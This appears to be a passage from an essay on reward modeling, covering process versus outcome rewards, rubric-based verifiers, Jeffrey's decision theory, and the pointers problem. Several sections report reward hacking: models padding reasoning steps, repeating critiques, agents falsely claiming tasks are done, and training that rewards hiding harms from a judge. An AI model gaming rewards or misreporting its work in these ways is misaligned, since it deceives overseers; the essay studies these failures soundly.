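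In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues tested step labels on MATH, a set of much harder problems, and found that process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision at getting final answers right. Their best model solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems. They collected about 800,000 step labels from people, some 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues had, and found that choosing which solutions to send to annotators reduced the number of labels needed. Harder problems and more labels may both explain why step feedback now improved final answers, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

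Wu and colleagues moved from math to ordinary text. In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2 to continue prompts without toxic language. An existing toxicity detector scored either the finished text or the text after each sentence. In the second case, each sentence's reward was the amount by which it lowered the toxicity score. If toxicity is 0 at the start, 0.1 after one sentence and 0.6 after two, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.5.

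These rewards add up to the score for the finished text, apart from a constant, so the experiment changed when the reward arrived but not what counted as good. Sentence rewards reduced average worst-case toxicity from 0.192 to 0.081, while the single reward reduced it to 0.130. Sentence rewards also produced more fluent text than the single reward. This is good evidence for the timing argument, though only for a small model writing at most 48 tokens.

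The second experiment used questions that need a paragraph-length answer. Annotators spent about six minutes per question whether they marked errors or compared whole answers. Given two answers, the reward model for completeness correctly predicted which one people would pick 70.9% of the time. A reward model for overall preference did so 57.2% of the time, not far above chance. Training on the three part scores produced fewer factual errors and more complete answers than training on preferences. When annotators compared overall quality on 200 test questions, they preferred the answers from the model trained on part scores 61 times and those from the other model 49 times, a gap that chance could explain.

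Improving one part score could also worsen another. When the researchers raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that the reward model classified as factually sound fell from 86% to 76%. When they removed the relevance score, the model copied long passages from its source material. Splitting the score into parts makes such trade-offs visible, but someone still has to choose the weights.

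### Why reasoning models went back to outcomes

After these results, one might have expected step rewards to take over. Instead, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model without any step labels, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded those with the right final result and the right format. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

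$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all have the right format, each right answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's score, as in the outcome version of the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A correct step in a wrong answer therefore gets a negative score. But a step that is more common in right answers than in wrong ones tends to be reinforced overall, so with enough samples the model can learn good steps that nobody has labelled. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

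DeepSeek tried process reward models early on but dropped them, for reasons listed in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step scorer invites reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better, and developers then have to retrain the scorer. DeepSeek also suspected that human ideas about good reasoning would keep the model from finding better methods.

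Reward hacking affects every kind of learned scorer, including those that score whole answers. R1, the successor to R1-Zero, also learned from reward models for helpfulness and safety. Its developers used such preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer use could lead to hacking. So although R1 shows that step labels are unnecessary when a program can check the result, it doesn't show that whole-answer scores work better when no program can.

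Step rewards create some extra ways to cheat, and *Stop Summation* (2025) documents several. When the algorithm credited each step with the *sum* of the rewards that followed, the model wrote more and more steps of general thinking and avoided steps that might be wrong, so it planned at length but solved little. Crediting a step with the *lowest* later reward removes the gain from padding. However, one way of setting the baseline penalized answers with more steps, and the model learned to write everything as one enormous step. The remedy was to add rewards for verified final answers, but a run in which the researchers doubled the step rewards still collapsed at training step 365.

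Later work mostly supports this caution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates process reward models as easier to hack than outcome reward models, partly because a model can earn reward for wordy steps with no content. *VeriGate* (2026) also advises against naively using their scores as the main reward. Process reward models may also transfer poorly. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that in earlier tests, existing ones typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticize each step.

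An alternative to predicting the quality of steps is to check them. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each step calls a component with declared input and output types, and a program checks that the step respects them. This requires no labels, and a model can't pass the check by writing confident prose. The method only works for steps that can be typed this way, and a step can have the right types and still be a bad idea.

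Robotics shows the same split between final and step-by-step scores. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones. Scores given during an attempt followed how far along it was more closely than whether the task's conditions held. These differ when a robot puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off, because the attempt has gone on longer but the task is no longer done. One model that was good at filtering finished attempts was the worst at detecting such reversals.

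### Rubrics and reasons

Programs can check a sum or a piece of code but not the quality of a short story. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe how rubrics and language-model judges supply the reward for tasks that programs can't check. They also warn that a reward becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence.

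In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), for example, a reward model wrote critiques of answers and earned reward when they matched critiques by people, which served much like rubric items. At first the reward measured only how many of the human critiques the model had covered, so the model learned to write far too many, and its benchmark performance fell. The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalized unmatched critiques. After long training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. In response, the researchers told the judge to check for repetition first.

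Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, also score reasons, and measured how often AI judges are right for the wrong reasons. They took expert comparisons of pairs of answers and used GPT-5 to split each expert's explanation into separate reasons, such as "response A exceeds the character limit". Another language model matched these one to one with the reasons given by the judge, so a vague remark couldn't count several times. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the experts' reasons that the judge also gave.

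Among the 19 models tested, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the experts' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency, which measures how well a model's reasons match the experts', was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on this measure. In one task, which asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, both models chose the right response. o3 checked the lengths and found three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini found none of them, and praised the response for its emoji and for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

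The researchers then trained judges with a reward that multiplies two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}, \qquad R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|} \sum_k P@k \cdot \mathbb{1}(k)$$

R_outcome is 1 if the judge picks the experts' choice and 0 otherwise. |R_h| is the number of expert reasons, 𝟙(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and P@k is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match. Suppose the experts gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match. If its verdict is right, the judge earns (1 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.42. It would earn 0.5 if the matches came first and second, and 0 if the verdict were wrong.

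Compared with training on verdicts alone, this training raised the average score on two benchmarks for judges from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model, and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one. A system trained with the larger judge as its reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for a system whose judge was trained on verdicts alone. The first system's advantage on a set of hard prompts was within the margin of error.

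Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding both verdicts and reasons brought that share close to zero. Rewarding reasons alone also failed, because the model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore make a good case for rewarding both. Their evidence that the judges reason more like people is weaker. The trained judge's rationale consistency rose by 12 percentage points on the kind of data it was trained on, but by only 1.4 on creative writing. A judge could also learn to list the reasons people usually give without basing its verdict on them.

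### When effort and success come apart

For an agent that uses a computer, the environment can spoil good work. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe an agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall before it can put the product in the cart. It did its job well, and the user got nothing. Their system, the Universal Verifier, therefore reports two scores. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. The process score is the share of rubric points earned:

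$$P = \frac{\sum_i a_i e_i}{\sum_i a_i m_i}$$

Here eᵢ is the number of points the agent earned on criterion i, mᵢ is the most it could have earned, and aᵢ is 1 if the criterion turned out to apply and 0 otherwise. Suppose a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the organic ones have sold out. The criterion about ordinary blueberries applies only if the shop has no organic ones.

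The two scores often differ. On the WebTailBench benchmark, the verifier judged that an agent based on GPT-5 carried out 63.5% of tasks well but achieved the user's goal in only 39.9%. On WebVoyager, an easier benchmark, the figures were 79.4% and 71.0%. Averaging the two scores would hide whether a low result came from the agent's mistakes or from obstacles on the website.

Writing the rubric was hard. Language models often added requirements that nobody had asked for, such as links to songs when the user only wanted the titles. When a single model call both wrote and applied the rubric, the criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done. An agent could also lose points on several criteria for one early mistake. To prevent this, the researchers scored each criterion taking the agent's earlier conclusions as given. For example, one agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member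 with the longest surname, and it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for choosing the wrong singer but not for looking up that singer's net worth. This method grades the agent's work fairly, but it can give points to work that leaves the user with a wrong answer.

To test the verifier, people labelled 246 recorded attempts. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On the 106 attempts that outside annotators labelled, the verifier's agreement with them was 0.58 for outcomes and 0.43 for process, about the same as their agreement with each other. People therefore agreed less on how well an agent had worked than on whether it had succeeded, which qualifies the claim that people judge parts more reliably. Wu and colleagues found better agreement on parts when the question was concrete, such as whether a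 sentence contains a false statement, which is less vague than whether an agent's effort was reasonable.

A rubric can't list everything an agent might do wrong. For example, an agent that was asked only to compare delivery times also added the product to the cart. The Universal Verifier therefore searches separately for side effects. It also gives screenshots priority over the agent's own account, because an agent can write that it has finished a task when it hasn't.

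### A sentence is not a fact

The problem with the agent's account affects every method that scores pieces of text. "The council has renewed the licence" may be relevant and well written, but whether the licence is valid depends on the council. In the question-answering experiment, annotators checked facts against passages that the researchers supplied. A sentence therefore counted as accurate if it agreed with those passages, and as an error if they didn't support it, even if it was true.

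Dividing the text more finely doesn't help, because sentences and facts don't correspond one to one. If a report says twice that the market stays, adding up sentence scores counts that fact twice. If the report never mentions Ben, no sentence can be scored for his displeasure. A rubric could include the criterion "Ben does not mind the market", but that criterion is about Ben rather than any part of the output, and checking it requires learning something about him.

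## The case for scoring propositions instead of worlds

The proposition "Ben does not mind the market" leaves nearly everything else open, including the weather and the price of vegetables. Someone who gives utilities to whole worlds can score it only indirectly, by averaging over the worlds in which it is true. Jeffrey's decision theory dates from the 1960s, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out its axioms. It gives propositions scores of their own, so an agent can have a score for "the market stays" without having one for any complete world.

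### Savage's outcomes

Economists mostly follow a different theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in a gamble as given, while Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. His theory keeps three things apart. A state is a way the world might be that the agent can't control. An outcome is something the agent cares about. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) puts it, the expected utility of an act f is

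$$U(f) = \sum_i P(s_i)\, u\bigl(f(s_i)\bigr)$$

where P(sᵢ) is the probability of state sᵢ and u(f(sᵢ)) is the utility of the outcome that f produces there.

Suppose the council can hold Saturday's market in the square or in a hall. The square is worth 10 if the day is dry and −5 if it rains, and the hall is worth 4 either way. With a 30% chance of rain, the square has an expected utility of 5.5, which is better than the hall. With a 50% chance, it has 2.5, which is worse. The forecast changes the square's expected utility by changing the probabilities P, which represent the council's beliefs. The utilities u, which represent its desires, stay at 10, −5 and 4.

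This separation is useful, but it puts heavy demands on how people describe a decision. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, lists three conditions:

- An act must lead to a definite outcome in each state.
- The value of an outcome must not depend on the state or the act that produced it.
- The probability of a state must not depend on the act.

Bradley's example is health insurance. Money may be worth more to someone who is ill and has to pay for help, so "full income, no insurance payments" doesn't describe an outcome fully enough to settle its value. The description would also have to cover support from family, public services, and state of mind. Buying insurance may also make people less careful about their health, so the probability of illness depends on the act. It is hard to meet all the conditions at once, because the detail needed to give an outcome a value that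 doesn't depend on the state also makes it harder to say which outcome will follow.

Savage also requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. If "a dry market in the square" is an outcome, one of the acts to be ranked produces a dry market in the square when it rains. The more detail the outcomes contain, the more of these impossible acts there are. Savage's proof uses constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state, and assumes there is one for each outcome. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) shows that two constant acts of different value are enough, as long as the theory gives utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes.

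Anything short of a complete world may also fail to be an outcome in Savage's sense. One of his own examples was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the swimmer might get cramp and drown, so how much we want the swim depends on how likely we think these things are. Broome accepts that complete possible worlds may avoid this problem, but nobody can show a complete world to a judge. When Ann tells the council that she would like the market to stay, she is evaluating a proposition, and her answer depends partly on what she expects to happen if it is true.

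### Jeffrey's averaging rule

In Jeffrey's theory, propositions are the objects of both belief and desire. Each has a probability P and a desirability U. For two propositions X and Y that can't both be true,

$$U(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,U(X) + P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

This is the expected desirability given that one of the two is true.

Suppose an AI system that advises the council thinks the market could stay in two ways. "It stays with shorter hours" has probability 0.3 and desirability 4. "It stays unchanged" has probability 0.1 and desirability −4. Then "it stays" scores

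$$\frac{0.3 \times 4 + 0.1 \times (-4)}{0.3 + 0.1} = \frac{0.8}{0.4} = 2$$

Now the system learns that most traders oppose shorter hours, and the two probabilities swap. "It stays" now scores (0.4 − 1.2)/0.4 = −2. If "the market closes" scores 0 both before and after, the system has switched from preferring that the market stay to preferring that it close. It likes shorter hours and dislikes the present ones as much as it did before.

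The score of a proposition can therefore reverse when only beliefs change. If a reward model is trained on a fixed score for "the market stays", that score goes out of date as soon as the news changes. Two judges who want the same things but expect different opening hours may also give opposite answers, which would look like a disagreement about values in the training data. Scoring the more specific propositions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the 4 for shorter hours is itself an average over cases where the market is quiet and cases where it is noisy.

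The rule avoids additive scoring's mistake with the brass band, where a band at eight was worth 3 and a band at six −8. If the system is 90% sure that the market would open at eight if a band played, "a band plays" scores 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1.9. At 50%, it scores −2.5. The desirability of "a band plays and the market opens at six" is a separate number that isn't calculated from the scores of its two parts.

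A proposition's score also has to lie between the scores of the best and worst ways for it to be true. A learned scorer might violate this rule. If it gave 5 to "the market stays" and at most 4 to every version that specifies the market's hours, an AI system could raise its score by leaving the hours out.

### What preferences can reveal

Bolker proved that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist if a person's preferences among propositions meet certain conditions. They must be complete, transitive and continuous, much as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. They must also satisfy two further axioms:

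- **Averaging:** if X and Y can't both be true and X is better than Y, then "X or Y" is worse than X and better than Y. If X and Y are equally good, "X or Y" is as good as each.
- **Impartiality:** suppose X and Y are equally good, and we join each to a third proposition Z that is better or worse than they are. If "X or Z" and "Y or Z" come out equally good for one such Z, they do so for every such Z. All three propositions must exclude one another.

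Impartiality is a test of whether X and Y are equally probable. If X were less probable than Y, it would dilute a good Z less, so "X or Z" would be better than "Y or Z". The axiom says the test must give the same result for every choice of Z. It is harder to motivate than averaging, and Jeffrey admitted, "The axiom is there because we need it".

Bolker's theorem also assumes that any proposition can be split into more specific ones, for example by adding whether a coin lands heads, so no proposition in the theory describes a complete world. The theory treats logically equivalent propositions as the same proposition, an assumption that a later section examines.

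The theorem gives two quantities that add up over incompatible propositions, the probability P and a second quantity ν. Desirability is their ratio, U = ν/P. In the market example, ν is 1.2 for shorter hours and −0.4 for unchanged hours, so it is 0.8 for "it stays". Dividing by the probability of "it stays", 0.4, gives a desirability of 2, as before.

These numbers are less certain than they look, because different beliefs and desires can produce exactly the same preferences. Broome gives the general rule for moving from one set to another. One example is to keep ν and replace P with P′ = 0.125ν + 0.9P:

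| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with shorter hours | 0.30 | 4 | 0.42 | 2.86 |
| Stays unchanged | 0.10 | −4 | 0.04 | −10 |
| Stays | 0.40 | 2 | 0.46 | 1.74 |
| Closes | 0.60 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |

Both versions obey the averaging rule and rank the propositions in the same order. They also rank all finer propositions in the same order, as long as none scores −7.2 or lower on the first scale. Choices among these propositions therefore cannot show whether a person finds the present hours fairly bad and fairly unlikely, or terrible and very unlikely.

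Savage's theory gives a single set of probabilities because it uses the person's preferences among more things, including bets the person may consider impossible. Jeffrey's theory can be made as precise by adding axioms about which propositions the person finds more probable, as the philosopher James Joyce has proposed. Its probabilities are also unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit. The obvious lesson for reward modeling is to ask judges what they expect as well as what they prefer.

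### Demski's argument against utility over worlds

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) uses Jeffrey's theory to criticize a common picture of rational agents, which Demski calls reductive utility. In this picture, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, a utility function gives every world a number, and a computer program can calculate that number to any desired accuracy.

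Demski first objects that if a world is a list of particle positions, a utility function that values beauty must include a beauty detector that works on particles. This becomes a serious problem when the agent's theory of physics changes. If an AI system scores towns by the arrangement of their particles and then learns that the world is made of fields, its utility function no longer has the right kind of input. Researchers call this an ontological crisis.

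A system that scores "the market stays" can keep that proposition and separately learn how markets relate to fields. Demski gives tables and quarks equal standing because an agent infers both from its experience. Demski finds it easier to believe that people have expectations about propositions than that they have a utility function. Demski has also described learned value functions in these terms, as the next section explains.

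The second objection is that some utility functions over worlds can't be computed. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with 0 for a day without a press and 1 for the day of the press. No program can compute the utility of every such string. To score the string of all zeros, the program would have to stop after finitely many digits and return a number close to −10. But another string has the same digits up to that point and a 1 just after it. The program would give that string the same score, though its utility is 10.

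An agent that scores propositions doesn't have to read the whole string. It needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, which it can revise each day. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never will, 1/4 that it will on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. If p is the current probability of an eventual press, the agent's situation is worth 10p − 10(1 − p):

| Days without a press | Probability of an eventual press | Desirability |
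|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

Each of these numbers is easy to compute. Pressing now is worth 10, so the agent presses on the first day.

Demski doesn't offer this as a solution to procrastination in general. If waiting brings some benefit, an agent can believe every day, coherently but wrongly, that it will press the button later, and never do it. Demski would prefer to replace Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms with logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities even to unproved mathematical claims so that no simple betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. Logical induction doesn't rule out endless procrastination either, and Demski counts this as an open problem for AI alignment.

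### Kosoy's replies

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, answered both objections in comments on Demski's post and in a later review of it. Kosoy agrees that changing concepts pose a problem but argues that a utility function can also solve it by taking as input a macroscopic description of the world, such as which people exist and how they are doing. Physics then provides a more detailed model of how these things change. The discovery of fields would alter the system's predictions about the market, but the utility function would still take people and stalls as its input.

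Demski replied that people use more than one macroscopic description. Someone may think about a town in terms of prices and trade, and then in terms of harmony and love. Combining the values in the two descriptions takes philosophical work, which may never be finished. Kosoy answered that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, so an AI system should learn how they change, and we shouldn't expect mathematics alone to reconcile them.

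Savage's theory can accommodate some changes of concept too. In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2016), a person can become aware of new outcomes and states, or of finer distinctions among old ones, and six axioms determine how their utilities and probabilities change. Some probabilities keep their ratios, so if someone gives dry weather 0.6 and rain 0.4, then realizes there is also a 10% chance of a flood, the first two would become 0.54 and 0.36. Rules like this keep a person's old and new values consistent, but they don't determine which arrangement of fields counts as a market.

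Kosoy's next criticism applies to any reward model built on Jeffrey's theory. The theory doesn't specify the language in which an agent forms its propositions or explain how it learns their desirabilities from observations, and there is no proof that an agent built this way would behave well. The theory does cover the simple case in which the agent becomes certain of E. The new desirability of X is then the old desirability of "X and E", so once the council has voted for shorter hours, "the market stays" scores 4. But this assumes that the agent already had a desirability for the combination. The averaging rule can reveal that a set of scores is inconsistent, but it doesn't determine which score to correct or where the first scores should come from.

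In Kosoy's counterexample on computation, a process picks a computer program at random at the start, by flipping a coin for each digit of its code. It then runs the program and presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. Anyone can simulate this process one day at a time. The probability that the button is ever pressed equals the probability that a random program eventually stops. No program can compute this number, called Chaitin's constant, to arbitrary accuracy. The desirability of the agent's situation depends on it, so no program can compute the desirability either. Demski's table works because of the particular probabilities it starts from.

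Demski has a possible reply, which came up in an exchange with another commenter. The usual theory of probability requires the chance of an eventual press to equal the sum of the chances for each day. Without this requirement, the agent may give "the button is pressed someday" any probability that fits the finitely many facts it has checked. The averaging rule permits this because it deals with only two propositions at a time. But Bolker's theorem includes a continuity axiom and propositions that join infinitely many others with "or", so the reply seems to need a weaker theory.

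Kosoy also doubts that we need utility functions like the one for the button. Small changes to it can leave an agent with no best choice. If pressing on day t has utility 10 − 1/t and never pressing has utility −10, pressing a day later is always slightly better, but never pressing is the worst option. Demski would settle for an agent whose losses stay within some limit, and wants a theory broad enough to include any coherent preferences people might have.

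The other commenter pointed out that the difficulty depends on how we describe worlds. If the only two outcomes are "pressed someday" and "never pressed", the utility function is a table with two entries. The only hard part left is finding the probabilities, which Jeffrey's theory needs as well. The issue hardly arises for current reward models, which take a finite input and always return a number.

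Demski showed that an agent can have coherent preferences without assigning a utility to any complete world, and that it can sometimes compute the score of a proposition when no program could compute the utilities of all worlds. In the comments, Demski conceded that the post describes a plausibly more useful alternative to one specific view that includes utility functions, which is not a refutation of them. Kosoy showed that a utility function can use everyday concepts, and that scoring propositions doesn't guarantee that the scores are computable. Neither has a worked-out method for learning what people want when their concepts keep changing.

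### Richness and austerity

Another argument for scoring propositions concerns agents that are part of the world they think about. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) sets two requirements for a theory of such agents. The theory must include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about itself (richness), and only events the agent thinks are possible (austerity).

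They argue that Savage's theory meets neither requirement. It keeps acts separate from states and gives probabilities only to states, so the council's AI system can't have a probability for "I will recommend keeping the market". The system might well need one, for example to predict what traders will do if they expect that recommendation. The theory also violates austerity by requiring the agent to rank impossible acts, such as one that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. In Jeffrey's theory, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true, and the agent can leave out anything it considers impossible.

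The argument from austerity is the stronger of the two. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* noted that a follower of Savage can get richness by stretching the definitions, since a "state" can include facts about the agent. The commenter also suggested that Jeffrey and Bolker ask for more in another way, because the agent must rank a large and highly structured set of propositions. Austerity removes the impossible propositions, but Bolker's theorem still requires the agent to rank endlessly many finer ones. Herrmann and his coauthors, answering a related question, point out that one can rank propositions without requiring the ranking to be complete.

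Jeffrey's theory can also be too austere, because it has to leave out propositions with probability 0. A physical constant might take any value on a continuous scale, so each exact value may have probability 0 even though one of them is the true one. If X had probability 0, the averaging rule would give "X or Y" the same score as Y, but under the averaging axiom that score must lie strictly between the scores of X and Y whenever they differ.

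A strict version of austerity also excludes thoughts about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The authors reply that these thoughts are often useful only for guiding future choices. If someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one of which contains $100, and picks the empty one, the thought "I should have chosen the other room" may help predict where the money will be next time. Pairwise comparisons of a chatbot's answers are useful in a similar way, because preferring an answer that the user never received can improve later answers. The authors accept that some thoughts of this kind can't be reinterpreted this way.

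Treating acts as propositions creates another problem, which Broome explains with a game between twins. Each twin can be nice or nasty. If both are nice, each gets 5; if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. You know your twin thinks as you do, so suppose there is a 90% chance you both make the same choice. "I am nice" then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and "I am nasty" has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice doesn't affect your twin's, and whatever your twin does, being nasty gets you more.

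Broome answers that desirability measures how good it would be for a proposition to be true, and that deciding what to do is a separate matter. It would be good news, for example, to learn that you are going to be nice. Herrmann and his coauthors make a similar distinction and note that Jeffrey's framework can be combined with a decision rule that counts only what an act causes.

A designer who scores propositions has to make the same distinction. Suppose the council's AI system has usually recommended keeping the market when trade was good. The proposition "The system recommends keeping the market" is then good news about trade, so it has a high desirability. If the system doesn't know how trade is going this year and chooses its advice by desirability alone, it will recommend keeping the market because that advice has usually come with good trade, even if giving the advice does nothing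 for the traders.

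## The case for scoring the concepts in a learned world model

Jeffrey's theory doesn't explain where an agent gets its propositions. For a learning agent, the natural source is its world model, the part of the agent that represents and predicts how things are. A world model includes observations, such as the brightness of a pixel, and latent variables, such as whether a trader is tired, which the agent infers but never observes directly. The proposal is that a reward model or value function should score the latent variables, because these are what people care about.

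### The pointers problem

John Wentworth argues for the premise about people in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Suppose an AI system tries to learn what someone wants by showing them snapshots of possible worlds and asking them to rank those worlds. In one world, a genocide takes place in an obscure country, but the snapshots don't show it, so the person ranks this world about the same as a similar one without a genocide. In another world, the snapshots include a news broadcast about mass graves, and the person ranks it low. The system may then learn to avoid *news* of mass graves and prefer worlds where atrocities go unreported.

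Showing more pictures wouldn't remove the difficulty. Wentworth's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People care about things they can't see, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet.
2. Nobody can take in the whole world, so people never find out how far it matches their values.
3. Even perfect reasoning from what people see and hear wouldn't settle the matter, because a smile may be a grimace.
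4. A complete list of particle positions isn't the right input either. People cared about trees and each other long before anyone knew about quantum fields.
5. The inputs to people's values are therefore high-level things that people infer, which are latent variables in their own world models.
6. People nevertheless want these things to be real. If an AI system tricks Ann into thinking that the traders are happy, she hasn't got what she wanted.

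Points 5 and 6 are hard to reconcile because a latent variable is part of a model, while Ann's wish is about the world. A latent variable may also correspond to nothing in the world, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

The formal version treats a person as choosing the action a with the highest expected utility:

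$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(Z) \mid a\bigr]$$

Here Z stands for the latent variables, and the expectation uses the person's own world model. The person never has to calculate u(Z) in full, only how it changes with the action. So u can depend on whether someone who vanished ten years ago is living happily, even if the person choosing never finds out. But choices reveal only the parts of u that affect those choices. If nothing Ann does affects a particular stranger, her behavior can't show how much she cares about them.

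An AI system could ask people to rank its possible actions instead of snapshots. This works only if people can predict what the actions will lead to, and some actions may not fit their concepts at all. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might have made no sense to a premodern thinker.

The system's predictions may therefore be wrong if it plans with the person's world model. But if it plans with a better model of its own, that model may lack the variables that the person's values depend on.

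Today's language models use words like "market" and "pleased" much as people do, so they very probably represent something close to these concepts. This makes one part of the problem look easier, but a designer still has to find the right internal quantity and attach the reward to it. A model could represent both "the square is clean" and "the judge thinks the square is clean", and training on the judge's approval may reward the second.

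### Matching concepts across models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) offers an early approach to the dilemma, starting with a utility function on the states of an old model. A map takes each state of a new model to a probability distribution over the old states, and the new state's utility is the average utility of the old states under that distribution. If a new state corresponds with probability 0.7 to "the market is thriving", worth 10, and with probability 0.3 to "the market is failing", worth 0, its utility is 7. The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, and translating a prediction from one model to the other and back should lose as little accuracy as possible.

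Such a map may be poor if the two models divide up the world differently. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that its own concept survives translation. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent variable that accounts for everything the observations have in common, so that once we know its value, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. The first agent can be certain that its variable Λ is a function of the other agent's, whatever the other agent's is, if and only if each observation alone determines Λ:

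$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. We can learn it from either of two distant parts of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one part don't help us predict those of the other.

The other agent could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, because knowing X₁ leaves no unexplained connection with X₂. The first agent's variable must then be readable from X₁ alone, and by the same reasoning from X₂ alone. Conversely, anything we can read from each observation alone is something they share, so any variable that explains their connection must include it. A version of the theorem also holds when the conditions are only approximately true.

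This is real progress on the pointers problem, but many things people care about don't meet the condition. For example, Ben may grumble at home but nod politely in the square. Two photographs of the square then don't determine how he feels, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two agents' models share a concept of his displeasure, though they may.

### Learning values from a mistaken judge

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study when a judge who misunderstands what an AI system did still reveals what they value. They describe an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand. The evaluators sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it, and their high ratings led training to reward the wrong behavior. If the designers had known what the evaluators believed, they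 could have attributed the high ratings to grasping.

The model has four parts:

- **Features** are high-level properties of a trajectory, such as "the hand holds the ball".
- **The ontology** λ gives the strength λ_ω(ξ) with which each feature ω is actually present in a trajectory ξ.
- **The reward object** R gives the amount R(ω) by which the judge likes or dislikes each feature.
- **The feature beliefs** ε give the strength ε_ω(o) that the judge believes each feature has after seeing an observation o.

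The true return of a trajectory and the judge's score for an observation are

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega), \qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_\omega \varepsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega)$$

The same R appears in both formulas. If the designers know ε, they can use the judge's scores to solve for R, then combine R with λ to get the true return.

Suppose a robot sweeps the market square, and a judge scores its work from photographs. On both Monday and Tuesday, the robot clears the square by pushing the rubbish into a drain. Monday's photograph shows the drain, but Tuesday's doesn't.

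| Day | What happened | What the judge believes | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Square clean, drain blocked | Square clean, drain blocked | −2 |
| Tuesday | Square clean, drain blocked | Square clean, drain clear | 4 |

Tuesday's score shows that a clean square is worth 4 to the judge. Monday's score of −2 then shows that a blocked drain is worth −6, because 4 − 6 = −2. Tuesday's true return is therefore also −2, although the judge gave it 4. An ordinary reward model that reads a full record of events would be trained on two identical days with different scores. If it minimizes squared error, it gives both days the average score, 1, so it rewards blocking the drain.

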